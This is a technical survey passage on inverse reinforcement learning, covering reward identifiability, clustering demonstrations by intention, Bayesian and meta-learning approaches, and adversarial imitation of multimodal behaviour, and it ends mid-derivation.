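# Inverse reinforcement learning for agents that differ, change or must be understood: problem formulations and assumptions

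## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the agent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the agent values it, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. A reward function is easy to write for chess, but not for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A person can often demonstrate such tasks more easily than score them.

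Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They intended them for teaching machines skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Economists had started on much the same problem in the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that economists and inverse reinforcement learning researchers reached nearly the same equations from separate starting points.

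### A world of nine squares

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and its discounted return is

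$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats.

A mouse starts in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid, with food in the top-left corner and water in the top-right. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The food reward is 1 for each step on the food square and 0 for each step anywhere else. The shortest route to the food takes three moves, and the mouse can then stay there by pushing against the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + \dots = 7.29$. If it wastes two moves on the way, its return is 5.90. The water reward is defined in the same way, with the water square in place of the food square.

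The inverse problem is to find a reward function $R$ under which a demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal, given $\pi_E$ and the rest of the MDP. The demonstrator is usually called the "expert" in the literature. In practice, only some trajectories produced by the policy are available.

### Copying, matching and explaining

Someone who only wants a machine to act like the demonstrator may not need a reward. Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. It is simple and often works, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that small errors carry the cloned policy into states the demonstrator seldom visited, where it has few examples to learn from and makes larger errors. Suppose that every recorded mouse ran up the middle column and turned left. A cloned policy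 that slips into the bottom-right square has no example to follow there, while an agent that has learned the food reward can plan a route from any square. One repair is to run the cloned policy and have the expert label the states it reaches, but this requires an expert who is still available, and with old hospital records there is none.

Rawat and Rust give a larger example of why a reward is useful. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has barely changed, so past behaviour gives almost no evidence of what people would do under a lower one. A team of economists estimated what Danish car owners value, then computed how those owners would trade cars under tax rates Denmark had never tried. A copied policy can't be used this way because it doesn't include the reasons for people's choices.

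Apprenticeship learning aims to match the demonstrator's performance. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng gave it its standard form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Two features will do for the grid: being on the food square and being on the water square. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. The policy's return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The mouse that runs straight to the food has totals of (7.29, 0), and the mouse with the detour has (5.90, 0). If the weight vector has length at most 1, then

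$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|.$$

So if a learner's feature totals are within some small distance of the expert's, its return is within that same distance of the expert's return, whatever the true weights are. The detour mouse's feature totals are 1.39 away from the expert's, so it can lose at most 1.39. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is negligible, without needing to recover the true reward.

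The third aim is to explain behaviour. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) call this descriptive modelling, which means fitting a model whose parameters a person can read as an account of the behaviour, for instance to check whether doctors took up a new guideline. The guarantee above is not enough for this aim. Fitted weights that perform as well as the true ones may not resemble them, so an auditor who has only that guarantee has not learned what the doctors care about. Hüyük and colleagues claim only to represent how an agent is effectively behaving, not to identify anyone's real intentions.

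### Noisy choice and maximum likelihood

Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and a strictly optimal agent is a poor model of them. If the model allows only the best action, a single wrong turn in the record has probability zero and rules out the true reward. Most methods therefore use a Boltzmann policy, which picks better actions more often:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

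Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent chooses at random when $\alpha = 0$, and its behavior approaches strict optimality as $\alpha$ grows.

The mouse starts on the top-middle square, with food on its left and water on its right, and its reward is the food reward. Going left has a $Q$ of 9. Bumping into the wall above wastes one step and has a $Q$ of 8.1, while going right or down has a $Q$ of 7.29 each. With $\alpha = 1$, the mouse goes left with probability 0.57, bumps into the wall with probability 0.23, and goes right or down with probability 0.10 each. With $\alpha = 5$, it goes left with probability 0.99.

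Researchers disagree about what the noise is. An early Bayesian method from 2007 treats it as error. The mouse plans as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, and then slips. In later "maximum entropy" methods, the agent accounts for its own future randomness when it plans, which changes the $Q$ values somewhat and gives what is called soft $Q$. Economists reach the same formula by assuming that the agent chooses perfectly, but based on factors the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that the last two accounts imply the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone which is right.

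Whichever story one prefers, the policy now assigns a probability to every recorded action, and fitting a reward becomes a statistical problem. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the reward. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\,|\,s_{i,t}),$$

where $i$ runs over trajectories and $t$ over steps. The computation has two layers. The outer one proposes a $\theta$, and the inner one solves the whole MDP for that $\theta$ to find out how such an agent would behave. For rewards that are linear in known features, with soft $Q$, the direction of improvement has a simple form: the feature totals in the record minus the feature totals that the model predicts. If the real mice spend more time at the food than the model does, the food weight goes up. At the optimum the two sets of totals agree, which is close to the condition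 that Abbeel and Ng had imposed directly.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even with unlimited data, the reward cannot be uniquely determined. If every square has the same constant reward $c$, every policy earns $c/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. A mouse that walks to the food every time could therefore be indifferent to it. No single experiment with an optimal agent can exclude this reward, a point that *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces back to the earliest formulation of the problem.

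Other changes to the reward leave behaviour alone too. Add the same constant to every square, and every policy's return rises by the same amount. Multiply every reward by a positive number, and the ranking of policies stays put. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3, and an optimal agent acts identically under both. (The constant is harmless only because the grid runs for ever. If the run ended on arrival at the food, a bonus for every step would pay the mouse to dawdle.)

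Neither of these matters much for learning what the mouse likes, since the units and zero point of the reward carry no meaning here. A more serious problem is that the optimal route shows that the mouse prefers food to water, but not by how much. If food is worth 1 per step and water 0.5, a mouse that starts at the bottom middle heads straight for the food. It would do the same if water were worth 0.99, nothing or a negative amount.

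Noise in the mouse's choices helps identify its reward. From the top-middle square, with $\alpha = 1$, a mouse that values only food makes about 5.5 left turns for every right turn. If water is worth half as much as food, the ratio drops to about 3.5. Assuming a Boltzmann policy also rules out a constant reward, under which the mouse would go each way a quarter of the time. But the choices directly reveal only the difference between the $Q$ values of two actions in the same state, multiplied by $\alpha$. A mouse that values only food but chooses more randomly, with $\alpha$ near 0.74, would have the same ratio of 3.5 on that square.

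A policy on the grid has 27 free numbers, three for each of the nine squares, because the four action probabilities in a square must sum to one. That is too few to determine a reward function with a separate value for every pair of state and action, which has 36. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) work out exactly which rewards remain possible under each model of choice.

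### The standard assumptions

All of this ambiguity arises even in the easiest setting, where the model of the agent is correct. The likelihood above adds up every recorded choice as though one agent with one $\theta$ had made them all. This assumes a single demonstrator (or several who are interchangeable), a single reward, and a policy that stays fixed over the whole record. Because the sum does not depend on the order of its terms, shuffling the state-action pairs from twenty years of decisions would not change the estimate, so a standard method cannot detect that an agent changed over time. Hüyük and colleagues object that real decision-makers are rarely so steady, and point to medicine, where clinicians revise their practice as knowledge accumulates.

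The fourth assumption is that the agent chooses near-optimally. It may make mistakes, but they must follow the Boltzmann pattern, in which mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. A mouse that habitually turns right, whatever lies there, breaks this pattern, and the fitted reward will be higher for whatever is on the right, as if the mouse preferred it.

The fifth assumption is known dynamics. The investigator must know how actions lead to outcomes, or have enough data to estimate this, and the agent must know it too. Economists call the requirement on the agent rational expectations. It matters because different combinations of wants and beliefs can produce the same behavior. A mouse that turns right at the top may want water, or it may want food and be wrong about where the food is. Some newer methods work from recorded transitions and never estimate $P$, but Rawat and Rust point out that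 they still implicitly depend on the agent's beliefs being correct. Conversely, an investigator can fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Economists did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0, which is fairly safe for professionals, and inferred what the servers believed about their own serves.

Two more assumptions usually go unstated. The analyst supplies the discount factor and, in linear models, the features. If the mouse cares about shade and nobody recorded shade, no weight on food or water will represent that preference.

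### When the record mixes intentions

Without the assumption of a single reward, the model includes unobserved quantities, such as which mouse wanted what. Expectation-maximization (EM) is a common way to estimate them. Suppose four mice each make ten turns from the top-middle square, counting only left and right turns, and go left 9, 8, 2 and 1 times. Assume there are two equally common kinds of mouse, with a poor initial guess that kind A goes left with probability 0.6 and kind B with probability 0.4. In the expectation step, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.96, 0.92, 0.08 and 0.04 that the respective mice are of kind A. In the maximization step, the algorithm refits each kind's probability of going left to all forty turns, weighting each mouse by its probability of being that kind, and gets 0.81 and 0.19. A second round gives 0.85 and 0.15, where the estimates settle.

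In IRL, the maximization step refits a reward for each kind, and the Boltzmann policy converts that reward into turning rates. Each round therefore requires solving a weighted IRL problem for each kind, which in turn requires solving an MDP. In this toy case, the food reward produces the rate of 0.85 at $\alpha = 1$ if we ignore the other two moves.

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can converge to the wrong estimates. If both kinds start with a rate of 0.5, every mouse is equally likely to be either kind, so both rates stay at 0.5. The algorithm does not choose the number of kinds or name them. A person adds a label such as "wants food" after reading the fitted reward.

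### Variation between demonstrators and variation over time

Hüyük and colleagues classify the field by what varies and by what a method tries to recover. They separate differences between demonstrators or tasks, which they call variation in practice, from variation over time, and they also consider whether the output is interpretable. The table below summarizes their classification.

| Problem | What varies | What the method recovers | Interpretable output | Agent changes over time | Course of the change recovered |
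|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Nothing | One policy | No | No | – |
| Apprenticeship learning | Nothing | One reward | Yes | No | – |
| Interpretable policy learning | Nothing | One policy | Yes | No | – |
| Multi-modal imitation | Groups | One policy per group | No | No | – |
| Compound-task learning | Sub-tasks | One policy per sub-task | No | No | – |
| Multi-task apprenticeship | Groups | One reward per group | Yes | No | – |
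| Ranked reward extrapolation | Samples of differing quality | One reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse soft policy improvement | Intervals of time | One reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change-point reward learning | Intervals of time | One reward per interval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse contextual bandits | Every time step | One true reward, and the agent's beliefs about it at each step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

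The last row is their own method, which traces how a learning agent's beliefs about rewards evolved. The original table has two more columns, which record whether a method follows change step by step and whether neighbouring estimates share information. Only their method meets both criteria. Authors tend to choose criteria on which their own methods do well, so the table is more useful as an overview of the problems than as a ranking of the methods.

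The map separates two kinds of method that are easy to confuse. Ranked reward extrapolation and inverse soft policy improvement both learn from an agent that changes, but each returns a single reward. Their purpose is prescriptive. They infer what the task rewards from a learner's improving attempts, so that a machine can do the task well. Change-point learning and inverse contextual bandits instead try to describe what the learner was pursuing at a particular time, such as the third week.

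Some of the table's entries are open to dispute. The table counts a method as "interpretable" if its output is a reward function or a model whose workings a person can inspect. Elsewhere in the paper, Hüyük and colleagues set a stricter standard, that a description should identify the factors behind individual decisions in language that experts in the field readily understand. A short list of weights meets this standard. But Rawat and Rust report a reward function with 360 million parameters, which researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The table would class it as interpretable, although nobody could read it.

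The two kinds of variation are also hard to separate. An agent that finishes one sub-task and starts another changes what it does over time. Hüyük and colleagues mark compound-task learning as having no changing agent, yet in an appendix they count the same example as handling non-stationary behaviour. Both classifications are defensible, because a mouse that eats and then drinks can be described as changing its goal or as having one goal with two parts.

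Each relaxation adds unknowns, which are easy to count in the grid example. The standard problem has two, the weights on food and water. With $K$ groups of mice, the unknowns are $2K$ weights, $K-1$ numbers for the sizes of the groups, a hidden label for every mouse, and $K$ itself. Twenty mice in three groups have six weights, two sizes and twenty labels. If a mouse can switch goals within a run, each step has its own label, and the model must also include a rule for how switches happen.

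Allowing the weights to change over $M$ intervals means estimating $2M$ weights and the $M-1$ dates that separate the intervals, as well as choosing $M$. If the weights can differ at each of $T$ steps, there are $2T$ unknowns for $T$ observed choices. Recording more choices does not solve this, because each one adds two more weights. Such a model works only if it links the weights at neighbouring steps, for example by assuming that they drift slowly, and the estimate then depends partly on the assumed rate of drift.

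A demonstrator who is still learning adds other kinds of unknowns: its initial beliefs, how it revises them, and the rewards it received along the way, which the record of states and actions omits. Requiring an interpretable model adds no unknowns and usually removes some, because a few weights or a small set of rules must account for everything the agent did. The model will still return a readable answer if the agent's real reasons do not fit that form.

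## Drivers with different goals: grouping demonstrations by reward

A commuter drives gently to the shops on Saturday and races to a meeting on Monday. A standard method fits one reward to both trips, so it describes a driver who is always in a moderate hurry. If the driver had labelled each trip with its purpose, an analyst could split the record and solve an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem for each purpose, but people seldom supply these labels. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that does not need them.

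They assume that at most $K$ reward functions produced the demonstrations. Each is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, and each of the $N$ trajectories follows one of them throughout. (A driver who changes plans halfway breaks this assumption; the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns an intention to every step instead.) There must be more trajectories than rewards, and every reward must have produced at least one trajectory. The apprentice then sees one more trajectory from the same population and must act to score well under whichever reward produced it.

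### Sorting and refitting

The procedure is the EM algorithm that sorted the four mice, with a reward in place of each kind's turning rate. For a given $\theta$, the $Q$ values come from

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a'|s')\, Q_\theta(s',a'),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the Boltzmann policy with $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent therefore allows for its own future slips when it plans. The formula also makes the likelihood smooth in $\theta$, so gradient ascent can maximize it.

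Maximum likelihood can infer preferences that a short demonstration does not establish. In one example, a single path crosses a five-by-five grid by one of many equally short routes and touches no puddle. Someone indifferent to puddles could have taken the same path, but the fitted reward still rates puddles below dry ground because doing so makes this path more probable.

In the expectation step, the algorithm computes the probability $z_{ij}$ that trajectory $\xi_i$ came from reward $j$:

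$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a|s)}{\sum_{l} \rho_l \prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i} \pi_{\theta_l}(a|s)}.$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the estimated share of trajectories that follow reward $j$. The maximization step updates the shares and the rewards:

$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad \theta_j = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i z_{ij} \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi_i} \log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

Any single-reward method that accepts weighted data can do the second update, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven.

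### Puddles and a highway

Their first test of the clustering used the puddle grid. One simulated expert walks around the puddles to reach the goal, and another ignores the puddles. The data contained five trajectories from the first expert and seven from the second. The researchers set $K$ to 5 to allow more clusters than experts. EM put the clear-cut trajectories in the right clusters and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. The five clusters contained two distinct policies and three copies, and a person had to look through them to find the two experts.

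Duplicate clusters do little harm to prediction, because their shares add up to the share of the original cluster. But with duplicates, the number of clusters is not the number of goals. To count goals, an analyst has to compare the fitted policies rather than the reward weights, because different weights can produce the same policy.

The second test used a simulated highway with three lanes and a strip of off-road ground on either side. The car moves at constant speed and can go left, go right or stay in lane. One person drove in four styles, for between ten seconds and two minutes at a time:

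| Style | Other cars | Going off-road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids them | Does not mind |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids it |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Does not mind |

The algorithm clustered the recorded drives with $K$ set to 6, and the apprentice then had to infer the goal behind a new drive in the Student style. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches: fitting a single reward to all the drives, old and new, and learning only from the new drive. Clustering scored higher than both under the Student's reward. Pooling mixes drivers who seek collisions with drivers who avoid them, and AI companies face the same problem when they pool ratings from people who disagree. Learning only from the new drive leaves the apprentice with just a few seconds of driving at first.

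The comparison supports clustering when distinct groups exist. The experiment created these groups by having one person act out four sharply different driving styles, and the published test covers only one of them. The comparison provides no evidence that ordinary drivers fall into a few types.

### Acting before the goal is clear

After a few seconds of the new drive, the apprentice may still be unsure which cluster it belongs to. Let $p_j$ be the probability of cluster $j$ given the drive so far, which Bayes' rule supplies, and let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be the weighted fraction of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's value under reward $r_j$ is $\sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\, r_j(s,a)$. Its expected value over the clusters is

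$$\sum_j p_j \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\, r_j(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a) \Big[\sum_j p_j\, r_j(s,a)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is a single reward function, the average of the cluster rewards weighted by the cluster probabilities. So the apprentice only has to solve one MDP with that reward.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same in every cluster, and nothing in the data supports this. Suppose food mice and water mice care equally about their goals, but water mice choose more consistently, with an $\alpha$ three times as high. A method that fixes one $\alpha$ for all mice can only fit the extra consistency as a larger reward, giving 1 for food and 3 for water. A new mouse stands midway between the two and is a food mouse with probability 0.7. The averaged reward is 0.7 for food and 0.9 for water, so the apprentice heads for the water.

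Rescaling every fitted reward to the same size would fix this example, but it would also assume that all agents' wants are equally strong, even those of a starving mouse and a well-fed one. Economists call this the problem of comparing utility between persons. Choices alone don't settle it, because they reveal reward only in combination with $\alpha$.

The average can also produce behaviour unlike that of any cluster. For example, the Student might have weights of −1 on collisions and 0 on going off-road, while Demolition has +1 and −1. If the two are equally likely, the averaged weights are 0 and −0.5. The apprentice then stays on the road and ignores other cars, whereas the Student steers to miss them and Demolition steers to hit them. This result is correct under the stated aim, since the expected gain from a crash is zero, but most people would still prefer an apprentice that avoids crashes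 until it knows whom it is working for. The derivation cannot account for that preference because it fixes the probabilities before the apprentice acts and does not let the apprentice wait or ask.

More evidence usually reduces the problem quickly. With the turning rates of 0.85 and 0.15 from the mouse example and equal starting odds, three left turns in a row raise the probability that a mouse is seeking food to 0.995. This confidence is justified only if the model is right. If a mouse turns left out of habit, the model still assigns a probability of 0.995 after three left turns, even though they aren't evidence that the mouse is seeking food.

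### Careless drivers and purposeful ones

Two drivers can have the same reward and differ only in how consistently they act on it. With a fixed $\alpha$ and enough clusters, such drivers can end up in separate clusters whose rewards differ only in scale. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) models the two differences separately by giving each trajectory one of $K$ rewards and one of $H$ temperatures. The temperature is $1/\alpha$, so a high temperature means erratic choices. The method centres the rewards and fixes their scale, because multiplying reward and temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged.

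Under these conventions, they prove that long enough trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures, the shares and both class counts. The proof assumes that the environment is known and that every state can be reached from every other. Trajectories of $2KH|S| - 1$ steps are long enough, which is 639 steps for two rewards, two temperatures and an 80-square grid. In simulations with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, selecting the class counts with a standard score that penalizes extra parameters gave the correct counts 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The model predicted actions slightly but consistently better than one with the same number of clusters and a single shared temperature. For two rewards and two temperatures, the gain was about 0.0018 in log-likelihood per action, or 0.9 over a 500-step trajectory.

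Zhu and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, and the version with four rewards and three temperatures scored best. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that flew south-west, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. This fits a hypothesis from ornithology that dominant older birds can hold on to local food, but nobody can check the fitted rewards against the storks' real ones.

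### Leaving the number of goals open

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give every demonstration its own reward instead of clustering, so they don't have to choose $K$. All the rewards come from one shared distribution, which the method estimates along with them. The reward estimate for a short demonstration can therefore draw on the other demonstrations. In simulated problems with one 50-step demonstration per task, the method's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while a version that assumed one reward for all tasks slowly got worse.

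The price is computation, because the answer is a probability distribution that the method has to approximate by random sampling. For a finite set of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf bound the expected error in the estimated values after $n$ samples by

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln n}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, values can be as large as 20, and guaranteeing an expected error below 1 requires about 4,800 samples. Halving the error requires more than four times as many samples.

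Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, keep the clusters but let their number vary. Their sampler takes one trajectory at a time and proposes either an existing cluster, with probability proportional to the number of other trajectories in it, or a new one, with probability proportional to a constant $\kappa$. If nine other trajectories sit in clusters of six and three, and $\kappa = 1$, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new cluster gets a reward drawn from a prior. The sampler always accepts a move that makes the trajectory more probable, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. Between these moves, it adjusts the clusters' rewards.

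They tested this on another highway simulator, with three kinds of driver and three short drives from each. The loss below is the return a driver would give up by following the best policy for the fitted reward instead of the best policy for the true reward.

| Method | Loss on recorded drives | Clusters found | Loss on a new drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drive fitted separately | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
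| EM, $K = 3$ | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, $K = 6$ | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Variable number of clusters | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when $K$ equaled the true number of clusters. Choi and Kim attribute this to EM settling on a poor local solution, which is less likely with extra clusters. Fitting each drive separately also had a lower average loss than either version of EM, though the results for EM with $K = 6$ varied so much that its difference from separate fitting could be due to chance. In a second experiment, on recordings of four players of a Mario game, EM failed to recover the players even after 100 restarts. The Bayesian sampler found five clusters, splitting one player across two of them and putting one trajectory in the wrong cluster.

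The constant $\kappa$ partly replaces $K$. Before any data arrive, $\kappa = 1$ implies about three clusters among 12 trajectories, and $\kappa = 5$ about six and a half. The investigator must also supply the prior on rewards and the value of $\alpha$. The advantage is that a new driver can have a new goal, whereas a method with fixed clusters must divide all its probability among existing goals. Choi and Kim's method still acts on an average of the possible rewards, so the problem of scale remains.

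Their sampler converged in less computing time than EM on an eight-by-eight grid, because EM runs complete reward fits in every round. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) reports that Bayesian methods remain hard to use where states and actions are continuous, as with a robot's joint angles.

### A head start on the next task

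Clustering explains the demonstrations already in hand. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim at tasks that nobody has demonstrated yet. They look for initial weights $\theta$ of a neural-network reward from which a little further training is enough. For each training task $i$, they take a gradient step on some of its demonstrations and measure the loss (the negative log-likelihood) on the others:

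$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The result acts as a prior, since it favours rewards within a few steps of $\theta$. It need not be a good reward for any task, and a new task's reward need not resemble a blend of old ones. But the training demonstrations must come grouped by task, which is the information that clustering does without.

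Xu and colleagues tested a learner in simulated houses, where it had to walk to an object or carry one to another room. After training on 1,004 tasks, it was given five demonstrations of each new task and succeeded on 77.3 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent before the demonstrations. The success rate was 65.4 per cent when the learner started from random weights, and lower still, at 60.8 per cent, when it started from weights trained on all the old tasks at once.

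*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for grouping. Its reward function takes an extra input, a latent variable that stands for the task, and a second network infers this variable from a single demonstration. The training objective favours generated behaviour that reveals the latent variable, because otherwise the reward function could ignore it. In one test, a point had to reach a target in a maze after the experimenters had moved the barrier to the other side. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. Policies copied from the demonstrations kept steering towards the old opening and scored about −29, as did an agent trained on one reward fitted to all the tasks.

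### Multi-task reward learning in 2025 and 2026

Setting $K$ too high produced only harmless duplicate clusters in the puddle grid, but Mone and colleagues recently found a much worse effect in Ess-InfoGAIL, a leading neural-network method. They tested it on a simulated one-legged robot with three true ways of moving and scored its clusters against the truth from 0 to 1. The score fell from 1.00 with $K = 3$ to 0.58 with $K = 6$ and 0.42 with $K = 12$. Cutting each true group in half would give six clusters and still score between 0.75 and 0.8, so the method had also mixed the groups together.

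Mone and colleagues' own method groups trajectories by how similar the movements are and only then fits a reward to each group, without needing $K$ in advance. It matched or beat the alternatives on all five simulated robots. On a robot arm that the experimenters had trained in six modes, it found twelve groups, because the arm could reach with its elbow bent either way. Mone and colleagues rightly present this as a discovery about the data, but it is misleading as an account of goals, because the true reward depends only on where the fingertip is, while each fitted reward also penalizes the other elbow position. Individually, these rewards were further from the true one than those of Ess-InfoGAIL with $K = 6$, and they came closer only after the researchers merged them.

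Other work addresses scarce data. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, extends EM clustering to existing records of students and patients, with no simulator. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) combines demonstrations of many tasks with a few of the target task. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every agent its own reward but assumes that the logarithms of their policies are all combinations of $k$ shared patterns. The method then needs only $k$ heavy computations for a thousand drivers, and it can use data from drivers in the south of a city to help infer the reward of a driver recorded only in the north. It infers the wrong reward for a driver whose habits do not fit the shared patterns.

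## Robot demonstrations of several skills: imitating each without a reward

A robot cart has to get past a post in the middle of a corridor. Half of the demonstrators steer one metre left of the centre line and half steer one metre right. They may all have the same goal of reaching the far end and pick a side out of habit. Grouping them by reward would then not separate them. An imitator can copy both ways of behaving, or modes, without inferring what the demonstrators want, but the most common kind of imitator fails to copy both.

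### Averaging two good actions

Count left as −1 and right as +1, and let the post extend half a metre on either side of the centre line. Behavioural cloning with continuous actions usually minimizes squared error. For a steering choice $a$, the expected error is

$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2 + \tfrac12(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1.$$

The minimum is at $a = 0$, which takes the cart straight into the post. Always going right would be safe, but it doubles the error to 2. More demonstrations don't help. If a share $p$ of the demonstrators go right, the clone steers to $2p - 1$, so it clears the post only when more than three quarters of them go the same way.

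Predicting a bell curve instead of a single number is little better. The best-fitting curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 38 per cent of the actions drawn from it hit the post. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives a robotic example. An arm can often reach the same point with quite different joint angles, and the average of two good sets of angles may not reach it.

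This problem does not arise for the mice in the grid, because they have only four moves and a Boltzmann policy gives each its own probability. Steering angles are continuous, so a policy cannot list a probability for each one.

### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces squared error with a second neural network, the discriminator. Its output $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrators. Training alternates between improving this estimate and changing the policy $\pi$ to make it wrong. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, write the objective as

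$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the learner visits some pair three times as often as the demonstrators do, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 there, and the next policy update discourages that pair. Steering into the post is easy to detect, since no demonstrator does it.

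The discriminator in GAIL serves as a temporary reward during training. It does not represent the demonstrators' goals, because its output is 0.5 everywhere once the imitation is perfect. GAIL also has to run the policy repeatedly, usually in a simulator, but this lets it correct the drift into unfamiliar states that is a common problem in behavioral cloning.

GAIL can still mix modes because it compares single state-action pairs, not whole trajectories. Li and colleagues trained it on demonstrations of drivers overtaking another car on the left or on the right. The learned policy overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. No demonstration followed that trajectory, although most of the policy's individual actions resembled demonstrated ones.

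### Adding a code to the policy

Li and colleagues give the policy an extra input, a latent code $c$. Before each run, the algorithm draws $c$ from a fixed distribution $p(c)$, such as a fair coin flip, and keeps it constant throughout. Ideally, the policy learns to choose left for one value and right for the other. The GAIL objective doesn't require this, because the discriminator doesn't receive $c$ as input. A policy that ignores $c$ and picks a side at random is just as hard to distinguish from the demonstrators.

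The remedy is to reward mutual information between the code and the trajectory $\tau$, which measures how much seeing the trajectory reduces uncertainty about the code:

$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) - H(c\,|\,\tau) = H(c) + E[\log P(c\,|\,\tau)].$$

The true posterior $P(c|\tau)$ is unknown, so a further network $Q$ approximates it. Replacing $P$ by $Q$ splits the expression in two:

$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) + E[\log Q(c\,|\,\tau)] + E_\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|\tau)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|\tau)\big)\big].$$

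The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound,

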